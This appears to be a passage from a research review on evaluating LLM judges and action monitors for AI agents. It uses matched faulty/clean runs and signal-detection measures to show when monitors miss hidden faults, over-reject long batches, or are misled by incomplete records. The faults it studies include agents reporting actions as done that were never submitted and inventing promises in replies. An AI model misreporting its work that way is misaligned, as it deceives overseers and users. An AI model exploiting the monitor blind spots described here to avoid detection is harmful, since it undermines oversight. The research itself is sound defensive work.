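The table compares two configurations of the same 14-billion-parameter model. One receives only the customer's request and the final reply, and the other receives every step along with an instruction to check each one.

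| Injected fault | Changes the reply? | Δ, reply only | Δ, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 0.66 | 0.96 |
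| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The zeros in the first four rows were inevitable because the reply-only judge received identical text for both members of each pair. Its hit rates on those four faults still ranged from 34% to 76%, which an ordinary evaluation would have reported as partial success.

Those hit rates reflected which kinds of case the judge tended to flag. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 requests about orders already refunded, but none of the other 50. Some faults, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund, can only occur where a refund is due. The judge often flagged refunds even when the run was clean, so it appeared good at catching these faults.

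Some researchers try to make hit rates more informative by separating "loud" faults, which spoil the outcome, from "silent" ones, which don't. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones. When Mohammadi subtracted the judge's flag rate on the clean parents, the difference (Δ) was 0.39 for loud faults and 0.05 for silent ones. All of that discrimination came from the two faults that change the reply.

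A hit rate can also change when the judge's ability to detect faults has not. Mohammadi later ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Hit rates on the four hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and flags on the 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. Δ was zero both times, so the judge could not detect these faults on either version, but anyone tracking only the hit rate would have concluded that it had become much worse at detecting them.

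The two configurations had different instructions as well as different views, so Mohammadi tested the other combinations. A judge shown only the reply could not detect hidden faults even when instructed to check each step. A judge shown every step but instructed to judge only the reply had a Δ of 0.69 on these faults. It flagged all 100 runs with an unchecked or unauthorised refund, 32 of the 50 with an invented product code, and 6 of the 50 that never read the policy. The full view was therefore necessary for detecting all four faults, while the instruction mattered only for invented product codes and unread policies.

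The 8-billion-parameter judge that flagged nearly every run, faulty or clean, was also shown every step. Its Δ was zero or negative on every fault. Yet it named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its output contained some information about where the fault was, even though its yes-or-no verdict contained almost no information about whether a run was faulty.

### Larger models and identical reports

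Mohammadi's judges are small by current standards, but a larger model can't detect a fault that its input doesn't contain. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) tested nine commercial models on reports, written for the test, in which an AI agent claims to have completed a software fix. The set included 30 matched twins with the same task, fix and wording, which differed only in a hidden label marking the work as sound or defective. None of the nine models accepted the sound work more often than the defective work.

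When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the nine models' acceptance rates for defective work ranged from 0% to 96.7%. The four models that accepted none of it also rejected the matching work without defects, so their 0% rate doesn't show that they could tell the two apart. When the evidence included an authenticated log listing the failed tests, all nine models caught every defect.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan are promoting a payment protocol that does not rely on bare reports of this kind, so the test suits their product. Any evaluator would fail to discriminate here, but the acceptance rates apply only to the reports they invented.

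### What no false alarms in 100 runs can show

Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, so the 95% interval for its true false-alarm rate has an upper limit of 3.6%. If the true rate were F, the probability of no false alarms in 100 runs would be (1 − F)¹⁰⁰. At F = 3.6%, that probability is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval.

At 5% prevalence, that limit allows a precision as low as 55%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the judge would have to correctly clear roughly 3,700 clean runs without a false alarm. Its precision at that limit would be about 98%.

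Even that calculation assumes that the clean runs resemble those in real use. All 100 came from one script, which follows the same order of steps with a single branch, so they probably include fewer confusing cases than 100 real runs would.

### Agents that work in health records

Ghafouri applied the design to agents that retrieve data and place orders in electronic health records. The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks on a simulated record system, with 15 medication tasks added. Two agents completed every task twice. A run qualified as a clean parent only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, which verified details such as the patient's identity, the dose and any required laboratory results. The final 193 parents were 137 agent runs and 56 scripted runs.

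Ghafouri then injected 416 faults of eight types:

- a wrong patient
- a dose ten times too high or too low
- a wrong unit
- an order that conflicts with a laboratory result, or a needed order left out
- a skipped laboratory check
- a misreported value
- an action reported as done but never submitted
- a wrong code for a test, drug or referral

Six open-weight judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters evaluated the runs and were shown more of the record at each stage. The table shows their average results when they were instructed to check each step.

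| What the judge receives | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The answer-only judges also had a Δ of about zero when the fault did change the answer, although theory doesn't require this. Suppose an agent reports a potassium level of 4.1 when the record says 3.1. The faulty and correct runs give the judge different answers, but both values are plausible, and the judge has no record to check them against. A fault can therefore change the text a judge receives without providing the evidence needed to recognise the fault.

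The record system's responses supplied that evidence. Compared with tool calls alone, they raised Δ by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported values. With the full record, including the agent's reasoning, overall Δ was 0.75.

Hit rates alone would have been misleading here. Ghafouri's rules gave 12 faults the highest harm rating, which covers permanent harm and death. All 12 were of types that leave the final answer unchanged, so judges who saw only the answer could not detect them. Yet when Ghafouri asked more generally whether each run was correct and safe, these judges flagged 89% of the 12, because they flagged most runs, including 56% of correct ones. When the judges also saw tool calls, they missed none of the 12 but flagged about four in ten correct runs. When they saw the full record and were told to check each step, they missed 6% of the 12 and flagged 6% of correct runs. Comparing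 only the misses on these 12 faults would have favored the tool-call view over the full record.

Subtraction also changes the results for skipped laboratory checks. With the full record, the judges flagged 95% of runs with a skipped check, but their Δ for this fault was at most 0.74. So they must have flagged at least a fifth of the correct twins, more than three times their false-alarm rate across all correct runs.

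### Specialist judges, panels and rule-based checks

In Ghafouri's study, repeated verdicts agreed in 93.4% of cases, but the judges had quite different levels of discrimination. With the full record and step-by-step instructions, their individual Δ values ranged from 0.67 to 0.81.

Medical training didn't help MedGemma 27B, the medical version of Gemma 3 27B, which had a Δ of 0.73 compared with 0.81 for the general model. It failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges flagged all nine. Nine cases are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, but they are enough to show that a medical model still needs to be tested as a judge.

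Combining all six judges raised Δ only from 0.81, the best single judge's score, to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. Mohammadi found a similar overlap among repeated samples from one model. A majority vote over three samples tripled the cost without a measurable gain, and in 32 of the vote's 42 misses on invented promises, none of the samples had flagged the run.

Adding a different kind of evaluator, a rule-based checker, to the clinical panel worked much better. The checker caught every skipped laboratory check and every action that the agent reported but never submitted, but it caught only 30% of wrong units and no wrong codes. A majority of the judges caught every wrong unit and wrong code. The checker alone detected 71% of faults, the majority of judges 87%, and the two together 97%. This fits the theoretical condition that a useful second evaluator must separate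 cases the first one confuses.

The 97% is only a hit rate. Every clean parent had to pass the checker to enter the test set, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The false-alarm rates of the checker and the combination on real runs remain unknown.

Even a good judge would produce many false alarms if clinical faults were rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct at a fault prevalence of 1%, and 63% at 5%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the injected faults, more than most judges did, but accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check.

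### Faults that judges miss in plain view

A judge needs a full view to catch some faults, but a full view isn't enough to catch all of them. The invented promises in Mohammadi's experiment appeared in the final reply, which both configurations received. In one example, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the run. The step-checking judge checked all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

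The experiment used four invented sentences. The judge caught one, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Its Δ of 0.18 therefore depends mostly on how often the apology appeared in the sample. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

Ghafouri's judges made a similar mistake. Misreported clinical values were the hardest type for them, with a Δ of 0.45 even with the full record. In nine of 40 reviewed "safe" verdicts, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record but did not treat this as a reason to flag the run.

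In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the decisive fact is always in the prompt. When that fact changed from safe to unsafe, six models' rate of "block" verdicts rose by 53 to 73 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked only 0.4% of the safe actions, but it missed nearly half of the unsafe ones, blocking 53.3%. Across the six models, the rise was 84 to 95 points when the fact was an explicit rule, but 31 to 47 points when it was a limit on scope or consent.

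Omissions are even harder for judges to detect. Fox and colleagues studied judges that read the transcript of a medical consultation and an AI-written note about it. In 293 pairs the faulty note left out a fact, and in 202 pairs it added or altered one. They measured the share of pairs in which the judge scored the faulty note lower than the other note in the pair, counting ties as half. For yes-or-no verdicts this equals (1 + Δ)/2, so 0.5 means no discrimination.

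Eight judge designs, all based on the same model, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. For the designs with yes-or-no verdicts, the best results correspond to a Δ of about 0.81 on added or altered content and 0.18 on omissions. On single notes, without a twin for comparison, the best-scoring design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes.

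Fox and colleagues suggest that an added statement gives the judge something to look up in the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no text to check. They therefore tried a method that first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one appears in the note. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes when run as a series of separate calls, and 36.9% and 6.2% when run as a single prompt. These are clear improvements, but both versions still miss most omissions, and both fail when the missing fact is restated elsewhere in the note.

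This may also help explain why Mohammadi's judge caught every skipped eligibility check. Its prompt included the desk's written procedure, which names that check as a required step, so the judge already had a list to compare the run against.

### When extra material makes a judge worse

Adding to what a judge sees can reduce the number of cases it tells apart in practice, although in theory it can't reduce the number it could tell apart. When Ghafouri added the agent's reasoning to the full record, discrimination on misreported values fell by 0.18. One possible reason is that reasoning built on a wrong value makes the value look better supported, but the study didn't test this.

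Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a much larger effect with outdated documents. They used technical standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose public index records when one standard replaces another. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cites the old standard, and three correct answers for comparison:

- an answer that cites the new standard
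- the same citation of the old standard, but for a date before the replacement
- a decoy, which cites an older standard that a newer one updates without replacing it

The earlier-date answer identifies judges that object to every old document. In a pilot study, one 32-billion-parameter model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. The decoy identifies judges that object whenever a newer document on the same subject is present. A judge was credited with catching a wrong answer only if it gave the replacement as its reason.

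The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some tests they also received a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers, but a simple lookup in the record would do as well. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

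| Judge | Texts only | Record states "in force" | Record states "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although the judges still had both texts. This happened even with the true statement "no replacement recorded". Performance fell again when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half, though the two halves shared 12 of their 24 errors.

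When the record was presented as an unverified note, or with a warning that it was incomplete, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 decoys when the record appeared authoritative, 8 with the warning, and 8 with no record. The warning seems more likely to have made the judge ignore the record than weigh it against the texts. The record was correct about every decoy, so weighing it would have given the judge little reason to flag more of them.

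The judges' skill with the texts alone is also limited. Every decoy they flagged had a title nearly identical to the newer standard's, so they may have been treating similarity as evidence of replacement. Some of these false alarms are debatable, because a few of the updates introduce a new version of a protocol, and a reader could reasonably prefer to cite the newer document.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

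All of these studies use faults that researchers introduced on purpose. Real faults may be subtler or more obvious, several may occur together, and the common types may be ones that nobody thought to inject. The estimates therefore depend on how realistic the injected faults are, except for the expected Δ of zero for hidden faults, where the judge receives the same text with or without the fault.

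Mohammadi provides the most direct comparison between injected faults and faults a model makes on its own. A 14-billion-parameter model ran 60 support cases without any injected faults. The rule-based checks found problems in 13, all cases of stopping early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops. The 7 it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which the injected faults never did.

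Of the 47 runs that passed the rule-based checks, the step-checking judge flagged 4. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 others. H − F is about 0.38 for the step-checking judge and 0.46 for the reply-only judge, so the large advantage of the full view disappeared on these runs. The sample is far too small to show that the reply-only judge is better. The checks couldn't detect two of the six fault types, and the same model served as both agent and judge. Still, early stopping changes the reply, so a reply-only judge may catch it. The value of a fuller view depends on what share of real faults don't show in the reply. Mohammadi's set can't be used to estimate that share, because its design fixed it at two thirds.

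Scripted clean runs can be misleading too. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the agent's steps to follow the script's order. The rule caught all 50 runs that skipped the policy and flagged none of the scripted clean runs. But on the model's own runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that had passed the other checks.

Ghafouri replies that most of the clean parents were real agent runs and that the injected faults resemble problems that agents have on their own. A quarter of the 1,260 unmodified runs broke at least one of the checker's rules. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions reported without being submitted, all of which resemble injected types. But Ghafouri compared only the grader and the rule-based checker on these runs, which shows that such faults occur naturally but does not show whether the judges would detect them as often as the injected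 ones. Of the 34 parents with medication orders, 32 were scripted, so the dosing results come mostly from artificial runs.

Two of the other studies are harder to defend against this criticism. Shah and colleagues used genuine replacements and the publisher's own index, so their answer key is sound, but they generated the answers from a template and chose the gaps at random. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that their reports are synthetic and plan to add real ones.

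Fox and colleagues went furthest by testing their judges on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. A separate review had verified omissions in 87 of them. None of the thresholds set on the artificial pairs carried over to these notes. After recalibration, the single prompt that lists and checks facts still detected more omissions than the best of the eight ordinary designs, at half the false-alarm rate. When the multi-call version flagged a note with a verified omission, it named the same missing fact as the reviewers about three quarters of the time.

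## Experiments that separate better judgment from greater strictness

When a new prompt or procedure makes an evaluator catch more faults, the evaluator may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be flagging more of everything. The hit rate rises in both cases, so researchers use the sensitivity index d′ and the criterion c to tell them apart.

Suppose an evaluator has d′ = 1.5 and c = 0. Rearranging the definitions of d′ and c gives its hit rate H and false-alarm rate F:

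H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the inverse of z. The evaluator catches 77% of faulty cases and flags 23% of correct ones. A developer then adds a line to the prompt telling it to be careful, which moves c to −0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged. The hit rate rises to 89% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. Tracking only hits would show a gain of 12 points, although the evaluator is no better at telling faulty cases from correct ones.

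| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (reluctant to flag) | 40% | 4% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 11% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 89% | 40% | 0.49 |
| −1.0 (quick to flag) | 96% | 60% | 0.36 |

Subtracting false alarms doesn't fully solve the problem, because Δ also depends on the threshold. It falls from 0.55 to 0.49 when c moves from 0 to −0.5. It can also rise without better judgment, since an evaluator that starts out very reluctant to flag, at c = 1, would gain 0.19 just by flagging more readily.

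Δ is the right measure of how well an evaluator works at a fixed threshold. d′ or AUC is better for testing whether a change improved the evaluator's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, or for comparing evaluators whose thresholds can still be adjusted. AUC is 0.86 in every row of the table when calculated from graded scores, but if the evaluator gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUC changes with Δ. A developer with only verdicts can still calculate d′, but has to assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width.

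*Beyond Accuracy*, the study in which suspicion increased, started from two rival predictions about language models that review another system's work. A longer, more rigorous-looking record of that work might make the reviewer gullible, lowering d′ and the hit rate, or suspicious, lowering c and raising false alarms on correct work. One explanation in the paper for greater suspicion is that a longer record contains more claims to confirm, and a reviewer may reject sound work because it can't tell which option a piece of evidence describes.

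### Judging an agent's plan before it runs

The most thorough experiment of this kind concerns AI agents that make purchases, issue refunds or change records. A monitor reads the agent's planned actions in batches and approves or rejects them before they run. Longer batches cost less per action and also seem safer, because monitors reject more of the faulty ones.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested whether that apparent safety is real. They took correct plans from a simulated online shop and from AppWorld, a simulated environment whose tasks involve several apps. They made a faulty twin of each plan by replacing one action with a wrong one that the environment would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order or exchanging an item for a variant nobody requested. Each judge saw the final 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions of the plan, always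 ending with the one that differed, and judged each twin in a separate call.

The shop set had 200 faulty plans but only 31 correct ones, which were all the environment offered. The AppWorld set had 190 faulty plans and 200 correct ones. Han and colleagues ran the original and changed versions of each action on the same copy of the database. In all 388 pairs they could check, the two versions left the database in different states, so the faults were real by the environments' standard.

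The instructions discouraged needless rejection by stating that a missing result is not evidence of an error and by requiring the judge to name a specific fault in a specific action for every rejection.

Before collecting any verdicts, Han and colleagues registered their main comparison and defined what would count as a rise, a fall, no change or an unclear result. A rise, for example, required a difference above 0.10 and a 95% interval that excluded zero. They also committed to reporting the false-rejection rate on correct plans beside every hit rate. They later added several tests, including those with graded scores and with commercial models, and registered them before running them.

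The table gives the results in the shop for Llama 3.3 70B, the main judge, and Claude Opus 4.8, the judge that did best on single actions.

| Actions judged at once | Llama: hit rate | Llama: false rejections | Llama: Δ | Opus: hit rate | Opus: false rejections | Opus: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 0.35 | 99% | 3% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.60 | 100% | 19% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.35 | 100% | 32% | 0.68 |
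| 5 | 92% | 81% | 0.11 | 100% | 74% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 0.03 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Llama's hit rate rose by 20 points, which met the registered definition of a rise, but its false rejection rate rose by 52 points. The hit rate alone would have looked like a success. At eight actions, four of the six judges rejected every plan in the shop, correct or faulty.

Δ was highest at one or two actions for all six judges in both environments. It also declined in AppWorld, but less steeply. Between one action and eight, Llama's Δ fell from 0.50 to 0.19 and Opus's from 0.66 to 0.29.

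Seeing only one action wasn't always best. Llama's Δ in the shop nearly doubled when it saw a second action, because it caught slightly more faults and rejected far fewer correct plans. When it saw only one action, it often flagged mismatches that didn't exist. In one case it rejected an exchange even though the requested and proposed items were identical.

### Worse perception or only a stricter threshold?

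We can't determine from those verdicts whether the judges became worse at telling correct plans from incorrect ones. Llama's rates at two actions correspond to a d′ of 1.69. If d′ had stayed there and Llama had only become stricter, rejecting 94% of correct plans, Δ would have fallen to about 0.06. A sample of 31 correct plans is too small to distinguish that from the observed 0.03.

Han and colleagues therefore queried the judges again, asking for a probability of error from 0 to 100, and calculated AUC from the answers. The table shows the results for the three commercial judges.

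| Judge and environment | 1 action | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, shop | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shop | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shop | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AppWorld | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AppWorld | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AppWorld | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

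In the shop, the judges got worse at ranking faulty plans above correct ones. Llama's AUC fell too, from 0.81 at two actions to 0.61 at eight. In AppWorld, the commercial judges' AUC fell much less, and for Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol most of the drop came with the second action. Between two and eight actions in AppWorld, only the smallest of the six judges had a clear drop in AUC, so the other five could have rejected more mainly because their thresholds became stricter.

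The highest H − F at any threshold on the scores shows how much a developer could recover by resetting the threshold. In the shop, it fell from 0.60 at two actions to 0.21 at eight for Llama, and from 0.50 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5 72B. For the three commercial judges, it fell by between 0.46 and 0.62. These H − F values are upper limits because each threshold was chosen using the same plans it was tested on.

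AppWorld had enough correct plans to choose the threshold on one half and test it on the other. With the threshold chosen this way, H − F fell from 0.53 to 0.34 for Llama and from 0.65 to 0.36 for GPT-5.6 Sol as the number of actions rose from one to eight. For Opus it fell only from 0.67 to 0.59, and the interval for that difference included zero. Resetting the threshold recovered half of the Δ that Llama had lost, but only 17% and 5% of what the two Qwen judges had lost.

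### Longer plans or missing results?

Batching changed the information available to the monitor as well as the number of actions it judged. Judges that saw one action at a time had the results of all earlier actions. When a monitor judges eight actions as a batch, none of them has run yet, so an order number that the agent plans to look up in the third action is still unknown when the monitor reads the eighth.

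To separate the two effects, Han and colleagues gave Llama the real results of the earlier actions in each batch. With eight actions in the shop, false rejections fell from 94% to 29%, hits fell from 97% to 78%, and Δ rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Adding a similar amount of meaningless text had no such effect. Most of the drop in Δ in the shop therefore came from missing evidence, although Δ was still below the 0.60 that Llama reached with two actions. In AppWorld, where many actions return little or nothing, the results raised Δ with eight actions only from 0.19 to 0.35.

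This helps with diagnosis but can't serve as a remedy, because the real results don't exist until the actions run. Replacing them with predicted results repaired almost nothing at eight actions.

Forcing the judges to accept or reject every plan, with no way to say that the evidence was insufficient, doesn't explain the shop result. When Llama could also defer, it deferred on 61% of the correct eight-action plans in the shop. On the shop plans it did decide, Δ was 0.18 at eight actions and 0.62 at two. In AppWorld, Δ was 0.49 at eight actions and 0.42 at two, and the difference was not significant.

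Combining verdicts didn't help either. A rule that rejected a plan if the judge rejected it at any of the five lengths caught every fault in the shop, but it also rejected every correct plan. A majority vote over the five lengths gave Llama a Δ of 0.27, less than half its Δ with two actions alone.

Han and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a short batch by testing it on their own cases, and that any safety argument should state the batch length and report false rejections along with hits. The second recommendation follows directly from the data, while the first depends more on the setup. The injected fault was always in the last action, but a side test found that judges were worse at catching faults in the middle of long plans, which strengthens the case for short batches.

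But the correct plans were probably harder to approve than those a monitor would usually see. On correct plans that another model had written for the shop, Llama's false rejections rose from 9% at one action to 29% at three, then levelled off (28% at eight). There was no matching set of faulty plans, so Δ for these cases is unknown. When a model had made the faults by itself, judges caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of them at three actions than at one, but both intervals included zero.

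### Models that refuse, act or answer

Three other studies apply the same measures to models that decide whether to refuse a request, take an action or trust an answer. The results show which kinds of change tend to move c and how an apparent change in sensitivity can mislead. They aren't evidence of how evaluators behave, because these models are not grading another system's outputs.

To study refusal, Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering helpfully, refusing harm or asking for clarification. Each priority was written at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt, and three commercial models received 28 to 30. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing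 a safe one as a false alarm.

The prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.55 under prompts that prioritised answering and 0.30 under prompts that prioritised refusal, and was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. Making the prompts more detailed lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44, and adding a default for uncertain cases lowered it further to 0.36. Average d′ did not differ significantly across the three levels of detail, staying between 2.35 and 2.41. The eight priorities had a small effect on d′, but the direction of the effect varied between models.

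With d′ at 2.4, moving c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the hit rate from 74% to 82% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 7%, so H − F rises from 0.70 to 0.75. The model started out reluctant to refuse, and the refusal prompt moved it closer to neutral. A developer who relied on H − F would wrongly conclude that the prompt had improved the model's judgment.

The differences between models were much larger, with d′ ranging from 0.98 to 4.08, but the top of that range is uncertain because it comes from one of the commercial models tested on very few requests. After the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1, the d′ of a model that sorts every request correctly depends only on the sample size. With 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, it would be about 3.6.

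The labels are another weakness. A small language model classified the responses without seeing the requests, and it agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105. Offering a safe alternative to a dangerous request also counted as a miss, so d′ here measures how selectively a model refuses rather than how well it recognises danger.

### When models decide to act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* introduces FlipAct, a set of 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would improve a situation. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a wet one. A rule calculates the evidence for acting:

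u = |v| − |v + m|

Here v is how far the situation is from normal and m is the change the tool makes. A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier with m = +2 brings it to normal, so u = 2, while a dehumidifier with m = −3 makes it worse, so u = −3. The correct answer is yes when u is positive.

Since every question has a known amount of evidence, the researchers could fit a curve to each model's answers:

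P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(u − τ)))

The slope a corresponds to d′, and τ, the amount of evidence at which the model answers yes half the time, corresponds to c. The study covers 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but the criterion did not follow the same pattern. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first needed far too much evidence before acting and the second needed too little.

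The researchers then tried to move the criterion. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguished its yes answers from its no answers, and added it while the model was running. They also trained four models to imitate copies of themselves modified in this way. On questions not used in training, τ for Qwen3 8B went from +2.33 to −2.11, while the slope changed only from 0.47 to 0.55 and accuracy from 60% to 64%.

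By contrast, training the same model on correct answers raised the slope to 1.09, moved τ to about zero and brought accuracy to 78%, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over consistently to other benchmarks.

None of the four models that imitated modified copies showed a significant change in slope. For two of them, including Qwen3 8B, the data were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change. Five outside benchmarks provide stronger evidence, with AUC staying within 0.02 of its original value for all four models.

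Some of the shift also came from a preference for the word "yes". Most of the shift changed sign under reversed wordings such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" A judge that answers yes-or-no questions could have the same preference, and asking each question in both forms would reveal it.

### Temperature and changing cases

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Cacioli tested whether raising it only shifts the criterion, c, as changing the rewards for hits and false alarms does in experiments with people. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which gave 168,000 trials. Correct answers were the cases to detect, and the evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Cacioli registered the prediction that c would change and AUC would not.

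Between the lowest and highest temperatures, discrimination (AUC) rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and the response criterion (c) rose from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4, but accuracy fell. The base version of Llama 3 8B answered 59% of one question set correctly at the lowest temperature and 34% at the highest.

At a higher temperature the model gives different answers, so the sets of correct and incorrect answers change, and their log-probabilities spread further apart. The apparent gain in sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that the model had more knowledge. Comparing d′ or AUC before and after a change requires the same set of cases both times. Evaluators normally meet this condition because the outputs they judge are already written, so this result doesn't predict how temperature would affect an evaluator.

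Prompts didn't shift the criterion (c) without also changing sensitivity either. Telling the models to be cautious moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

### When the two bell curves have different widths

The usual formula for d′ assumes that the evidence has the same spread for faulty and correct cases. If the spreads differ, the calculated d′ changes with the threshold even when the evaluator's ability to tell the cases apart stays the same.

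Suppose the evidence has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for correct cases, and mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2 for faulty cases. The evaluator flags anything above a threshold t, so z(H) = (1.5 − t)/2 and z(F) = −t. The formula then gives d′ = 0.75 + 0.5t.

| Threshold t | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 84% | 69% | 0.5 |
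| −1.5 | 93% | 93% | 0 |

Only this evaluator's threshold moves as it becomes stricter, so its AUC stays at 0.75. Its d′ falls to zero, which wrongly suggests that it has lost all its sensitivity. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes a similar case in human perception, in which an observer who can detect a signal gets a d′ of zero because their criterion is so lenient.

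The assumption failed in all 42 of Cacioli's conditions. When z(H) is plotted against z(F), the slope s of the line equals the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the cases to detect. Equal spreads give s = 1, but most of Cacioli's slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. A measure that allows for this is

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

In the example, s = 0.5 and d_a is 0.95 at every threshold. Cacioli's paper multiplies z(H) by s in its printed formula, which would be correct if s were the inverse ratio, so its AUC values are safer to rely on than its d_a values.

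*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* recommends d_a for memory research and warns that the data may not support many published differences in sensitivity. It also acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested how often d_a misses real differences.

Unequal spread could easily distort the results of the study of agents' plans. Llama's rates in the shop give a d′ of 1.69 at two actions and 0.37 at eight. Most of that fall may not reflect a loss of sensitivity, because if s were 0.5, the change in threshold alone would have lowered d′ to about 0.50. The drop in AUC, from 0.81 to 0.61, is much better evidence that Llama's ranking of the plans got worse.

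The refusal study has no such check. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that their curves assume equal spread and don't come from varying a threshold. Prompts that prioritised answering had the highest c and a higher d′ than two of the other priorities. Unequal spread could produce this pattern. The differences in d′ were at most 0.21, so they may not reflect any change in discrimination.

The slope can't be estimated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* illustrates the usual test, which treats each level of a listener's confidence as a separate threshold. If the spreads are equal, d′ is about the same at every level and the curve of H against F is symmetric. One of the paper's two example listeners met this condition and the other clearly didn't.

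*ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* points out that every single-number measure of accuracy implies a curve. For H − F, the curve is a straight line along which the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise by the same amount. A developer who collects graded scores can plot the evaluator's actual curve for the old prompt and the new one. If the new prompt only makes the evaluator stricter, its results will fall further along the same curve.

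## Audits of safety judges against trusted labels

An audit uses unaltered outputs from evaluations, whereas the matched-pair experiments rely on faults that researchers inserted. Researchers obtain a trusted label for each output, either from people or from a program that has a record of what happened, and compare each judge's verdict on that output with the label. Because the outputs have no matched counterparts, the result depends heavily on which outputs the researchers label and what the labels mean.

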